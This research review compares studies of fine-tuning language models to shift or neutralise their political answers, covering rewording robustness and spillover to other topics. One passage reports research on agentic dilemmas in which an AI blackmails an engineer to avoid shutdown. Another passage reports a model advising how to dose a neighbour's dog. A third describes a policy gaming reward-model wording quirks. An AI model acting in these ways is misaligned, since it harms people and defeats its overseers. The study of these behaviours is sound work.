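### Comparing the published numbers

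Several experiments use small political datasets to push a model towards one side. They show how much data it takes to change political answers, although the change isn't a fix. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) did this to two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using DPO with LoRA. They began with posts from Truth Social, a network with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama3-70B, selected suitable posts and wrote an instruction for each that the post could answer. It then wrote one reply for the desired side and one for the other.

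The researchers made 2,800 right-leaning pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones, and the models trained on them with DPO moved in the intended direction. In one right-leaning pair, the instruction asks how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred reply relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, among others, and the rejected reply on outlets such as the *New York Times* and the BBC. The researchers had also tried SFT on a larger dataset made up of the posts themselves (9,000 and 11,000 examples). This shifted the models too, but the sample answers are curt and careless, while those from the DPO models are fuller. The method changed along with the data, so the cleaner data may not be the only reason for the improvement.

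The testing was limited. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to five prompts, one of them a repeat, and the models also took the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. Agiza and colleagues tracked the scores during training but didn't try smaller sets of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether 300 pairs would have worked.

Two other studies used SFT with fewer examples. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) trained on up to 1,000 partisan answers written by GPT-4. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) shifted GPT-4.1's politics with between 50 and 200 answers written by Claude Opus 4. The table compares all these experiments and Phan and colleagues' Political Consistency Training.

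| Study | Training method | Number of examples | What counts as an example | What changed | How far the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and Dennison | SFT | 80 | Question with a professionally written answer | Political rating rose from 2.38 to 3.58 out of 5 | 40 new questions, five of them political |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | RLHF with LoRA, after SFT | 300 | Answer rated by three to five people | Neutral answers rose from about 80% to 99% | 30 held-out topics, same ten question templates |
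| Phan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with model judges, LoRA | 1,000 | Prompt with no human label | Even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% | Anthropic's paired prompts, several judges |
| Agiza and colleagues | DPO with LoRA | 2,300 or 2,800 | Pair of answers written by a model | Lean moved to the chosen side | Five prompts and a questionnaire |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT | 100 to 1,000 | Question with a partisan answer written by a model | Lean moved to the chosen side | Topics outside the training set, plus a questionnaire |
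| Graham and colleagues | SFT | 50 to 200 | Question with an answer written by a model | Lean moved to the chosen side | Many topics outside the training set |
| Zhou and colleagues | SFT | 1,000, plus 30 conversations | Prompt with a chosen answer | General helpfulness and conversation | 300 prompts and ten conversations, not about politics in particular |

The numbers in the third column are hard to compare because an "example" can take anything from seconds to hours of human work. The 300 answers in the PaLM 2 experiment took 900 to 1,500 human ratings. Writing three neutral drafts took one to two hours, so the 172 answers that raters accepted as neutral would have taken about 57 to 115 hours, not counting review by colleagues.

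Testing a fix also takes labels. Solaiman and Dennison used 80 training examples, but testing each model took 40 × 3 × 3 = 360 human ratings.

Methods that need no human labels get their judgements from a stronger model. Phan and colleagues used Gemini, and Agiza and colleagues used Llama3-70B to generate what a conservative or a progressive would say. This costs far less than hiring people, but the trained model may also pick up whatever the stronger model treats as the political middle. A developer who reports a small number of labels should therefore report how many judgements came from people and how many from models.

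### What happens when the number changes

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the same RLHF fix for political answers with different numbers of human labels. The closest test, by Chen and colleagues, used SFT and pushed the model toward one political side.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or 1,000 example answers about gender and sexuality, all left-leaning or all right-leaning. They then measured its lean on the economy, race and immigration, on a scale from −1 (every answer left-leaning) to +1 (every answer right-leaning). On the economy and race, where the model already leaned left, 100 left-leaning examples moved it almost to −1, and using 500 made little further difference. Training on 100 right-leaning examples moved it far to the right on both topics, and additional examples had a diminishing effect.

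The results differed on immigration, where the original model was fairly neutral. Training on 100 left-leaning examples moved it to about −0.7, but the first 100 right-leaning examples hardly moved it, and it shifted only slowly as the researchers added more. Because 100 examples can greatly change a model's answers on one topic and barely affect them on another, a developer has to check each topic separately.

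Making a model neutral probably takes more care than making it partisan. Partisan examples all push the model the same way, and it can't go too far. A neutrality fix has to stop in the middle, and if it overshoots on immigration and falls short on race, it has failed on both, even if the average across topics looks neutral.

The other evidence comes from outside politics or measures something simpler:

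- Solaiman and Dennison trained the largest GPT-3 on increasing numbers of examples and found that punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60. They didn't publish a similar curve for the political ratings.
- Zhou and colleagues increased the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model up to 16-fold, with no improvement in helpfulness as graded by ChatGPT. Training on more varied questions and better answers did help.

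A developer with 300 labels might gain more from labelling 100 answers on new topics than from labelling 100 more on topics the dataset already covers. To find out whether 300 is enough, the developer can train on the full set and on random subsets of, say, 75 and 150, with several subsets of each size, and compare the results on held-out topics. If the score is still rising at 300, more labels will probably help. This takes computing time but no extra training labels. The answers should be scored on supporting detail as well as neutrality.

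Stronger models may need fewer examples. Solaiman and Dennison predicted this from their results, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 shifted more than the smaller Llama-2-7B. All these models are now old, so we can only guess how far the trend continues. A model that learns neutrality from fewer examples will presumably also pick up a labeller's slant from fewer.

A small political dataset can affect a model even in a large training run. Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 partisan answers into 52,000 general examples, and the model's political lean still shifted substantially. This fits Schulman's memory of the 30 examples, and it means a developer may not need a separate training stage for the fix.

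### The chance of missing a wording

Small datasets have gaps, and it's easy to work out how large the gaps are likely to be. Suppose a certain wording makes up a share $p$ of the political requests a chatbot receives, and the developer labels $n$ requests chosen at random. The chance that none of them has this wording is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a particular wording makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 80 labelled examples has a 45% chance of missing it ($0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$), and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). If the wording makes up 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it, and the developer would need about 3,000 labels to reduce that to 5%. On a service with a million political requests a day, a wording that makes up 0.1% of them appears in 1,000 requests a day.

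Finding the wording once may not be enough. If it appears in 1% of examples, a random sample of 300 will contain it three times on average, with only an 18% chance of five or more.

A model won't always fail on a wording that is missing from its training set. The corrected GPT-3 did well on questions unlike any it was trained on. But if the test questions come from the same small sample as the training examples, the developer won't find out which missing wordings the model does fail on.

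Random sampling is an inefficient way to fill these gaps. To get five examples of a wording that appears in 1% of requests, a developer would have to label about 500 random requests, or could write five. So the ten questions that Solaiman and Dennison added after their first tests probably helped more than another ten broad ones would have. Random requests are still useful for finding wordings that nobody at the company would have thought of.

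### When a fix needs more labels

A few examples can bring out what a model has already learned, but they can't supply facts it hasn't. Solaiman and Dennison warn that their method may work poorly for cultures that are underrepresented in the pretraining data. That data may cover the American abortion debate in detail and contain very little about a land dispute in north-east India. If 300 American examples have trained the model to give two sides with supporting evidence in every answer, it may well make up the evidence when asked about the Indian dispute. More labelled answers would help with the disputes they cover, but giving the model a search tool is likely to be cheaper.

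Refusals that a developer has trained heavily into a model are probably also hard to fix. GPT-3 and LLaMA came straight from pretraining and had not been trained to decline political questions, so the 80 examples and the 1,000 examples had little to undo. Both results are therefore weak evidence about a chatbot trained on thousands of examples not to discuss Taiwan's status. To fix such a chatbot, a developer needs enough examples in which a refusal gets a low score. The data should also include some requests that the model should still refuse, or the model may learn to answer everything.

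Fine distinctions also take more labels. LIMA's 1,000 training examples included 13 in which the answer declined all or part of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It had learned to spot openly harmful requests but was less reliable when the harm was implied. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep the dog quiet, the model recommended an antihistamine and explained the dosing.

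Political slant also ranges from an open rant to a single loaded word. In the PaLM 2 dataset, only 20 of the 300 answers fall in the score band that covers subtle slant, and some of those may have scored there because they were uninformative.

The number of labels needed rises steeply as two answers get closer in quality. If people prefer the fairer answer 90% of the time (a gap of about 2.2 points in the Bradley–Terry model), ten comparisons will usually show which one they favour. If they prefer it only 55% of the time (a gap of 0.2 points), it takes about 380 comparisons before the 95% interval excludes an even split. Settling a single distinction that close, such as whether "claimed" is less fair than "said", would take more comparisons than the whole PaLM 2 dataset contains.

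## Whether a fix survives rewording

A fix can work on the exact questions a developer tested and fail when a user rewords them. The PaLM 2 experiment hardly tests this, because its old and new topics shared ten question templates. Most of the evidence on rewording comes from studies that measured models' political answers without trying to correct them. Those studies still matter because a developer needs to know how much answers change with wording alone before crediting a change to training.

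### Four ways to reword one question

Suppose the developer has corrected the model's answer to "Should cities cap rents?" Users could vary the question in at least four ways.

| Change | Example | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is it a good idea for cities to limit what landlords can charge?" | Everything of substance |
| Leading question | "Why do cities let greedy landlords bleed tenants dry?" | The facts and the range of views, though the answer can acknowledge the user's anger |
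| Different task | "Write a two-minute speech about rent caps for a council meeting" | The quality of help that each side would get |
| Later turn | After several messages about being evicted, the user asks, "So should cities cap rents?" | The facts and the range of views, though the answer can take the eviction into account |

A different answer is clearly a failure only when the rewording is a paraphrase. If the user asks for a speech in favour of rent caps, a one-sided speech is correct by Anthropic's standard but wrong by the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as a pass for each kind of rewording before running the test.

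### How far wording alone moves an answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The paper identifies 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

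The models often didn't choose an answer when the prompt didn't force them to. Of ten models tested in January 2024, even the most compliant, Mistral 7B, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63% argued both sides of the proposition. A successful neutrality fix would produce more replies like these, and a forced-choice test would either discard them or make the model pick a side.

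The researchers then required GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to choose an answer and varied only the opening question, using ten near-identical versions such as "What is your view on the following proposition". When they asked how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the propositions, it scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one, where negative numbers mean left-wing and libertarian. When they told it to "state your opinion", it scored −3.2 and −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14.

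Changing the task had a large effect too. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to take a clear stance in a blog post, a podcast or another open format. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition, so the multiple-choice format may encourage agreement. The written answers were a little more stable, but GPT-3.5 still took both sides on 13 propositions, depending on the format.

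*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire on the grounds that models lean in the same direction across different tests. The paraphrase results fit this, since both models stayed on the left-libertarian side in all ten versions. A consistent direction is enough to establish that a model leans left, but measuring a fix also requires a score that stays stable when the prompt is reworded. Changing a few words in the prompt moved GPT-3.5 from −3.2 to −1.5 on the economic scale, a shift that a developer would probably take as a success if it followed training.

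In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tried harder rewordings. They took 239 policy statements from voting guides in seven European countries and gave each one three paraphrases, a version with "not" added, and a version that reversed the meaning without "not". They also used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer options, and collected 30 responses to every prompt. For comparison, six students answered a sample of the statements.

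The table shows how closely answers to the original statements agree with answers to the reworded ones, measured by Cohen's kappa. A perfectly consistent respondent would score 1 on paraphrases and −1 on the two reversed versions. A score of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | "Not" added | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
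| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students when a statement was paraphrased, but far less consistent when it was reversed. For example, a model may agree that cities should cap rents and also that they should not. Some of what looks like a political lean is therefore just a tendency to agree, and a developer who tests only paraphrases won't see it.

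Ceron and colleagues measured political lean only on statements where a model's answers passed every consistency check. A developer could choose training targets in a similar way. If the model takes a side on rent caps in only one of ten wordings, the failure may be mostly noise, and the labels would be more useful on a question where it takes a side in eight of ten.

The larger models in this study were generally more consistent. All of them are now old, and current models probably handle negation much better.

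### Requests that people really make

People rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) builds its prompts from real users' requests for help with writing. The researchers made templates by replacing the subject of each request with a blank, and kept the spelling mistakes. They combined 3,916 templates with 212 issues, each worded neutrally, positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively, to make almost 2.5 million prompts. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models from late 2024, collected five answers to each prompt, and used Llama 3.1 70B to grade the stance of every answer.

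With neutral wording, each model took the same stance in at least half its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those its usual stance was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided. On 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The Swedish election study, which used a very similar design in 2026, found that some newer models still had strong default stances.

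These results can fit with the questionnaire studies, despite seeming to contradict them, because the threshold for a consistent stance is only half of a model's texts. A model that supports rent caps in 55% of its texts and is neutral or opposed in the rest would meet it. So a model's average lean can hold across a thousand wordings while its answer to any one of them remains hard to predict. This is a strong reason to average over many wordings in a before-and-after test.

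The positive and negative versions are the closest *IssueBench* comes to leading questions, although they openly ask for a stance. When asked, GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote positive texts on 167 issues and negative texts on 197, though on many of these issues it usually added a brief mention of the other side. Röttger and colleagues also found that the more often it wrote purely positive texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely negative ones on request (a correlation of −0.65). Correcting a model's default answers might therefore make it help both sides more equally, but this is a guess because the study involved no training. Angry questions are probably a harder test than these prompts, since OpenAI found more bias on charged prompts than on neutral ones.

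The best evidence that a political fix can carry over to other tasks comes from Political Consistency Training, which used reinforcement learning with model judges. Its training prompts asked only for information or explanations, but the model also became more even-handed on Anthropic's paired prompts, which include requests for essays and funny stories. Tasks don't all improve together, though. Mythos 5.1's gain over Mythos 5 came from only two kinds of request, so developers should report a separate score for each task.

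All of these tests use single requests, so they don't directly show whether a fix lasts into later turns of a conversation. LIMA did poorly in longer conversations, and adding 30 examples largely fixed the problem, which suggests that a political dataset should include some conversations too.

### When the reward model reacts to the wording

In RLHF, the developer can add reworded questions to the policy update without collecting new labels, because the reward model scores the answers. This helps only if those scores are correct, and they can also depend on how a question is worded.

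*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. It used 28 kinds of changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or putting everything in quotation marks. The accuracy of ten leading reward models fell substantially, across model types and sizes. On maths problems, swapping the formats in which the right and wrong solutions presented their final result cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. The reward model had apparently learned to favour a format as well as a correct solution.

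The researchers also trained their own reward model on ratings of general conversations. Paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat and by 11.8 points on safety questions, which test whether a reward model prefers refusals where they are appropriate. The benchmark has no political category, but safety questions are probably the closest.

Suppose a reward model scores a balanced answer about rent caps at 1.2 and a slanted one at 0.9. If rewording can shift each score by half a point, the slanted answer may score 1.4 and the balanced one 0.7, and the policy update will then make slanted answers more likely. And if "critics contend" scores higher than "opponents say", the policy will learn to write "critics contend" everywhere, which raises its reward without making its answers any fairer.

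Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by having a language model paraphrase each training answer and penalising the reward model for scoring the two versions differently. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ with human rating $s$, and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The researchers usually set $\alpha$ to 10. For an answer that people rated 4, if the reward model gives the original 4 and the paraphrase 3.5, the loss is $0 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$. If it gives both versions 3.8, the loss is 0.04. Training therefore pushes the reward model to score both versions the same, even if that score is slightly off from the human rating.

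This roughly halved the accuracy lost on chat across all the alterations, from 15.3 to 7.9 points. On safety questions, it cut the loss from paraphrasing from 11.8 to 3.9 points. However, accuracy on the original safety pairs fell from 84.6% to 78.9%, and accuracy on the altered ones also fell slightly. The researchers suggest this happened because their training data contained no explicit safety examples. A developer who wants the method to work on politics should therefore include political answers in the data.

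The more robust reward model also led to better answers. The researchers used it to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, and in some tests they then trained a model on the chosen answers with SFT. Llama 3 70B compared the resulting answers with those obtained using the standard reward model and preferred them up to 59% of the time. The researchers did not test the more robust reward model with reinforcement learning.

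This method is harder to use on political text because a language model asked for a paraphrase may keep the basic meaning but add a slant, for example by changing "the senator said" to "the senator claimed". Training the reward model to score those two sentences alike would train it not to penalize slant, which is the fault the developer wants to fix. Someone should read, and preferably rate, a sample of the paraphrases before they are used for training.

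### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training on more examples of a wording that fails can improve the test result without solving the wider problem. Their work deals with fictional dilemmas rather than politics. In these dilemmas, an AI agent can do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

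Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. The researchers generated scenarios much like the tests and used SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers to similar scenarios, and in these answers the model was more likely to reason openly about its ethics and values. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind, about 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.

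But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader automated audit. Another dataset did better. In its conversations, the user rather than the model faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the 1% result and produced the model with the best overall score in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

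Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it is quicker to experiment with, but they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In one reinforcement learning experiment, they kept the users' requests the same and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The model then improved somewhat faster on the dilemma tests, so varying only the text around a request can apparently help.

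In a political version of the advice data, a teacher might ask how to present rent control fairly to a class. The answer would explain why some wordings favour landlords or tenants, and which arguments each side would expect to hear. This approach may not work as well for political balance as it did for blackmail, because people agree much more about blackmail. But comparing it with simply adding more balanced answers about rent control would take little work.

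The model's earlier training also affects how widely a fix generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents came first. This suggests that the same 300 labelled answers could generalise differently in two models, though this work isn't about politics either.

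Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is writing about alignment in general, not politics, but political even-handedness is one of the traits Anthropic trains into Claude's character. A developer should therefore expect a fix to be narrow until tests show otherwise.

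### A test for rewording

A reasonable test would use ten wordings of each of 100 political questions: three paraphrases, one reversed version, a leading question from each side, three writing tasks and one later turn in a conversation. None of these wordings should appear in the training data. The developer then runs the original and corrected models on all 1,000 prompts and grades both sets of answers with the same judge. The average score alone is not enough, because it can hide two different problems.

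The first is that many questions may fail in at least one wording. If the model succeeds 95% of the time on each of ten wordings, and failures are independent, the share of questions that pass all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions, each worded 10 ways, and passes 95% of the 1,000 prompts. If failures were independent, about 40 questions would fail at least once. For 95 questions to pass every wording, the success rate on each wording would have to be about 99.5%. Real failures tend to cluster, so the number of questions that pass every wording also depends on how the failures are spread. If all 50 failures come from five questions, the other 95 pass every time, and the developer should work on those five topics. If each failure comes from a different question, only 50 questions pass every time.

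A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some failures have nothing to do with wording. To allow for this, the developer can also ask each question ten times in its original form. If only 60% of the questions pass all ten attempts, rewording didn't cause the failures in the other 40%.

An average can also hide one bad wording. If a fix works 98% of the time on nine wordings and 68% of the time on a tenth, the average is still 95%. The tenth could be the angry leading question, which real users may send constantly. The developer should publish the worst wording's score next to the average.

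The worst of ten scores will be low partly by chance. If the model's true success rate were 95% on every wording, and each wording were tested on 100 questions, the lowest score would typically be about 91% or 92%. Before retraining, the developer should test the worst wording on a fresh set of questions. If the model still does badly, the developer should add examples of that wording to the training data and use new wordings in the next test.

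## Effects on topics that were not in the training data

A developer who corrects a model's answers on abortion also wants the correction to apply to gun control, because nobody can label every dispute. In the PaLM 2 experiment, neutrality carried over to the held-out topics. But training can also change answers on subjects the developer never considered, and these changes may go unnoticed. Researchers have mostly studied this spillover by training models towards one political side, which makes a shift easy to see, and nearly all of them used SFT.

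Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that training GPT-3.5 on partisan answers about one topic can shift its answers on others. They trained it on one topic at a time, after removing questions that touched on any of their five other topics. A model judge classed 5% of its answers about science as right-leaning before training, and 41% after training on right-leaning answers about race. The test may overstate the effect because the model was prompted for "a distinct political ideology", but the original model received the same prompt.

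Those training answers took a side on purpose. A developer might expect careful, factual answers on a narrow subject to be safer.

### Harmless-looking data

Graham and colleagues tested this with data that a company could plausibly use. They had Claude answer 200 technical economics questions twice, from the perspective of a right-leaning school of economics and then a left-leaning one. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base favours taxing consumption, while the left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth. The answers are dry and defensible, mention no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation check.

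Other datasets were smaller. One had 100 short answers about musical taste, with a preference for either country or hip-hop. Another had 62 answers on business and finance. A third had 50 answers to workplace questions, in the voice of a human resources consultant who cares about diversity. When an employer considers ordering everyone back to the office, the consultant warns about the burden on caregivers and disabled employees.

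The researchers used SFT to train a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, then asked each copy about subjects such as criminal justice, medicine and history before 1900. Each model, including the original, answered every prompt several times, and a GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a prompt is the trained model's average score minus the original model's, so a negative shift is a move to the right.

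Graham and colleagues use this shift to define two measures. Breadth is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much further the model moves after training than after seeing five of the training examples in its prompt.

Both economics datasets shifted the model significantly in all ten political categories. The table gives the average shifts, including those for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained with LoRA.

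| Training data | Answers | Average shift, GPT-4.1 | Average shift, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 | +0.087 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 | −0.039 |
| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.152 | +0.046 |
| Balanced economics | 200 | about −0.05 | −0.060 |

The original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.58, so the right-leaning economics data moved its average to about 0.4 and the left-leaning data moved it to about 0.75. The GPT-4.1 figure for balanced data comes from a second tally in the paper, in which each partisan dataset moved the model by 0.20.

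The workplace data had 90% of the effect of the left-leaning economics data, with a quarter as many answers. The finance answers had 73% to 78% of the effect of the matching economics data, even though they were about topics like pricing and revenue forecasts. Training also shifted answers on food, work and other everyday subjects, but it barely changed answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

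An average shift can also hide alarming answers. When asked about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, the model trained on right-leaning finance answers replied that the text "hit a nerve".

Because GPT-4.1 was scoring answers from versions of itself, the researchers had three other models rescore them. The new shifts correlated with the originals at 0.98 or higher, but their sizes differed. The average effect of the right-leaning economics data was 0.14 with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 0.20 with GPT-4.1. A test that used no judge showed shifts in the same directions. Given a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the original model picked the left-leaning one 70% of the time, compared with 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training.

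The effect also occurs when the training text was not written by a model. Training GPT-4.1 on questions and answers copied from the websites of conservative and libertarian think tanks moved it right by 0.07, and training it on text from progressive think tanks moved it left by 0.11. This is a weaker test of spillover because some of that text was openly political.

It isn't clear why Gemma moved less than GPT-4.1, because the two models differ in both design and training settings. Halving the rank of Gemma's LoRA adapter reduced the leftward shift from 0.087 to 0.060, so a smaller adapter may limit spillover, but it may also limit how well the model learns the intended change.

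### What balanced answers did

Training GPT-4.1 on balanced data, which consisted of textbook answers to the same 200 economics questions, moved it to the right in all ten political categories. This is the most important result for a fix meant to make a model neutral. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting point.

The same numbers also fit a more welcome explanation, that the model learned to be balanced and applied this to every subject. The original model was slightly left of the midpoint, so a rightward shift of 0.05 took it from 0.58 to about 0.53, which is closer to neutral. On Gemma, training on the balanced answers moved the model to 0.52, further right than training on the right-leaning answers did. If that explanation is correct, 200 neutral answers about economics made the model a little more neutral about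 crime, medicine and the environment.

However, training on the balanced economics data also made the model produce more extreme right-wing content. The researchers used 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, such as race science, and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original model scored 0.09, and the trained model 0.28. The judge was told to penalise answers that give "both sides" to bigotry, so the model may have started presenting racist claims as one side of a debate. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the score down by cause, but it is the failure to expect from a dataset that contains only two-sided answers.

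Tone explains part of the rightward shift but less of the extreme content. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in an ordinary chatbot voice, the shift fell from 0.05 to 0.02, and with balanced finance answers it was 0.01. The models trained on these two datasets still each scored 0.22 on the extreme prompts. A developer who measured only political lean would have concluded that the datasets had almost no side effects.

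### An inferred persona

One explanation for spillover is that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers, then answers every question as that person would. An economist who distrusts regulation probably also has conservative views on crime, and a model trained on a large amount of human writing will have learned that association.

Graham and colleagues favour this explanation because the shifts seem to fit a character more than a party line. The model trained on right-leaning economics engaged with race science when the question sounded academic, but resisted conspiracy theories. Another model learned to answer questions about music like a snobbish professor of classical music. It gave conservative answers about transgender people and relatively left-leaning ones about the environment. The researchers based this on reading the outputs, and they acknowledge in their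 workshop slides that they don't yet know the mechanism.

Some of their own results are hard to explain with a persona. They asked the economics models 160 questions about physical direction, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork or which way to stir soup. The original model chose the option associated with "right", such as right-hand or clockwise, 47% of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics did so 54% or 55% of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics about 40%. Conservative economic views give no reason to prefer these directions, so the training must have strengthened, at least in part, something tied to the word "right" itself.

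Training on narrow data can also change a model's political answers without shifting them in any sensible direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, used SFT to train one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite teams from the American South, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each dataset had about 100 examples. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

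The two models changed in similar ways. Both became more supportive of gun rights, and their support for Immigration and Customs Enforcement often fell from 5 out of 9 to 0. Their answers also became less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal model why it had rated its support for abortion at 9, one reply began "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or that training may have made their answers noisier. Either could also happen when RLHF is used to fix a model's answers on political topics. A developer who sees answers change on an unrelated topic should read some of them before concluding that the model has acquired an ideology.

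### Shared political neurons

The other main explanation is that a model uses some of the same internal parts for many political topics, so training that adjusts them for one topic also affects the other topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these parts in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used SFT and the partisan answers from Chen's team.

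For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the same model. They then ran both versions on the same text and compared the activity of each neuron, a small unit that outputs one number for every token. The difference score for neuron $i$ is

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

where $a_i[j]$ is the neuron's activity at token $j$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A neuron that behaves identically in both versions scores 0. If its activity differs by 2 at half the tokens and by 0 at the rest, it scores $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

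The researchers listed the highest-scoring neurons for each topic, about 5% of the total. They used the term "general political neurons" for those on all six lists (about 4.35% of the total) and "topic-specific neurons" for the others on each list (about 0.65%).

When the activity of the general neurons was copied from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it wrote, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying only the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly moved answers on that topic.

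This is good evidence that the general neurons contribute to the slant, but weaker evidence that they are specifically political. Nearly nine in ten neurons on each list were on all the lists, and some may respond to tone or to any strong opinion. The result is also compatible with the model adopting a persona, which it would have to represent somewhere, possibly in these neurons.

Zhang and colleagues then used the finding to limit spillover. Their method, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during training, so that the model has to learn the new stance with the rest of its weights. They measured spillover as the typical change in lean on the five topics outside the training data, on a scale from −1 to 1:

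$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} \sum_{t} \left(S_t^{\text{trained}} - S_t^{\text{original}}\right)^2}$$

The paper reports an average reduction of 20% in the models' lean on a topic, but its tables suggest that this means about 0.2 points on the scale. Llama 3.1 8B's average lean fell from 0.63 to 0.42, or by a third, and the other three models' fell by 35% to 40%. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had no such benefit.

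For Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the general neurons roughly halved spillover from answers about crime (0.85 to 0.43) but hardly reduced it from answers about science (0.55 to 0.51). The test prompts included a request for a political slant, and the judge could choose only "left" or "right", so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a model that is meant to answer neutrally.

InhibitFT suits a developer who wants to change a model's answers on only one topic. It could be a poor choice for making a model more neutral in general, because freezing the neurons that carry a slant across topics might also stop neutrality from spreading to other topics.

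### What is known about reinforcement learning

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which Graham and colleagues list as a question for future work. Reinforcement learning might cause less spillover, because the model adjusts its own answers instead of imitating another author's whole style. But a reward model with a political slant could still spread that slant to other topics.

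Political Consistency Training, which did use reinforcement learning, also moved the model's policy choices towards the centre, a spillover that was probably welcome.

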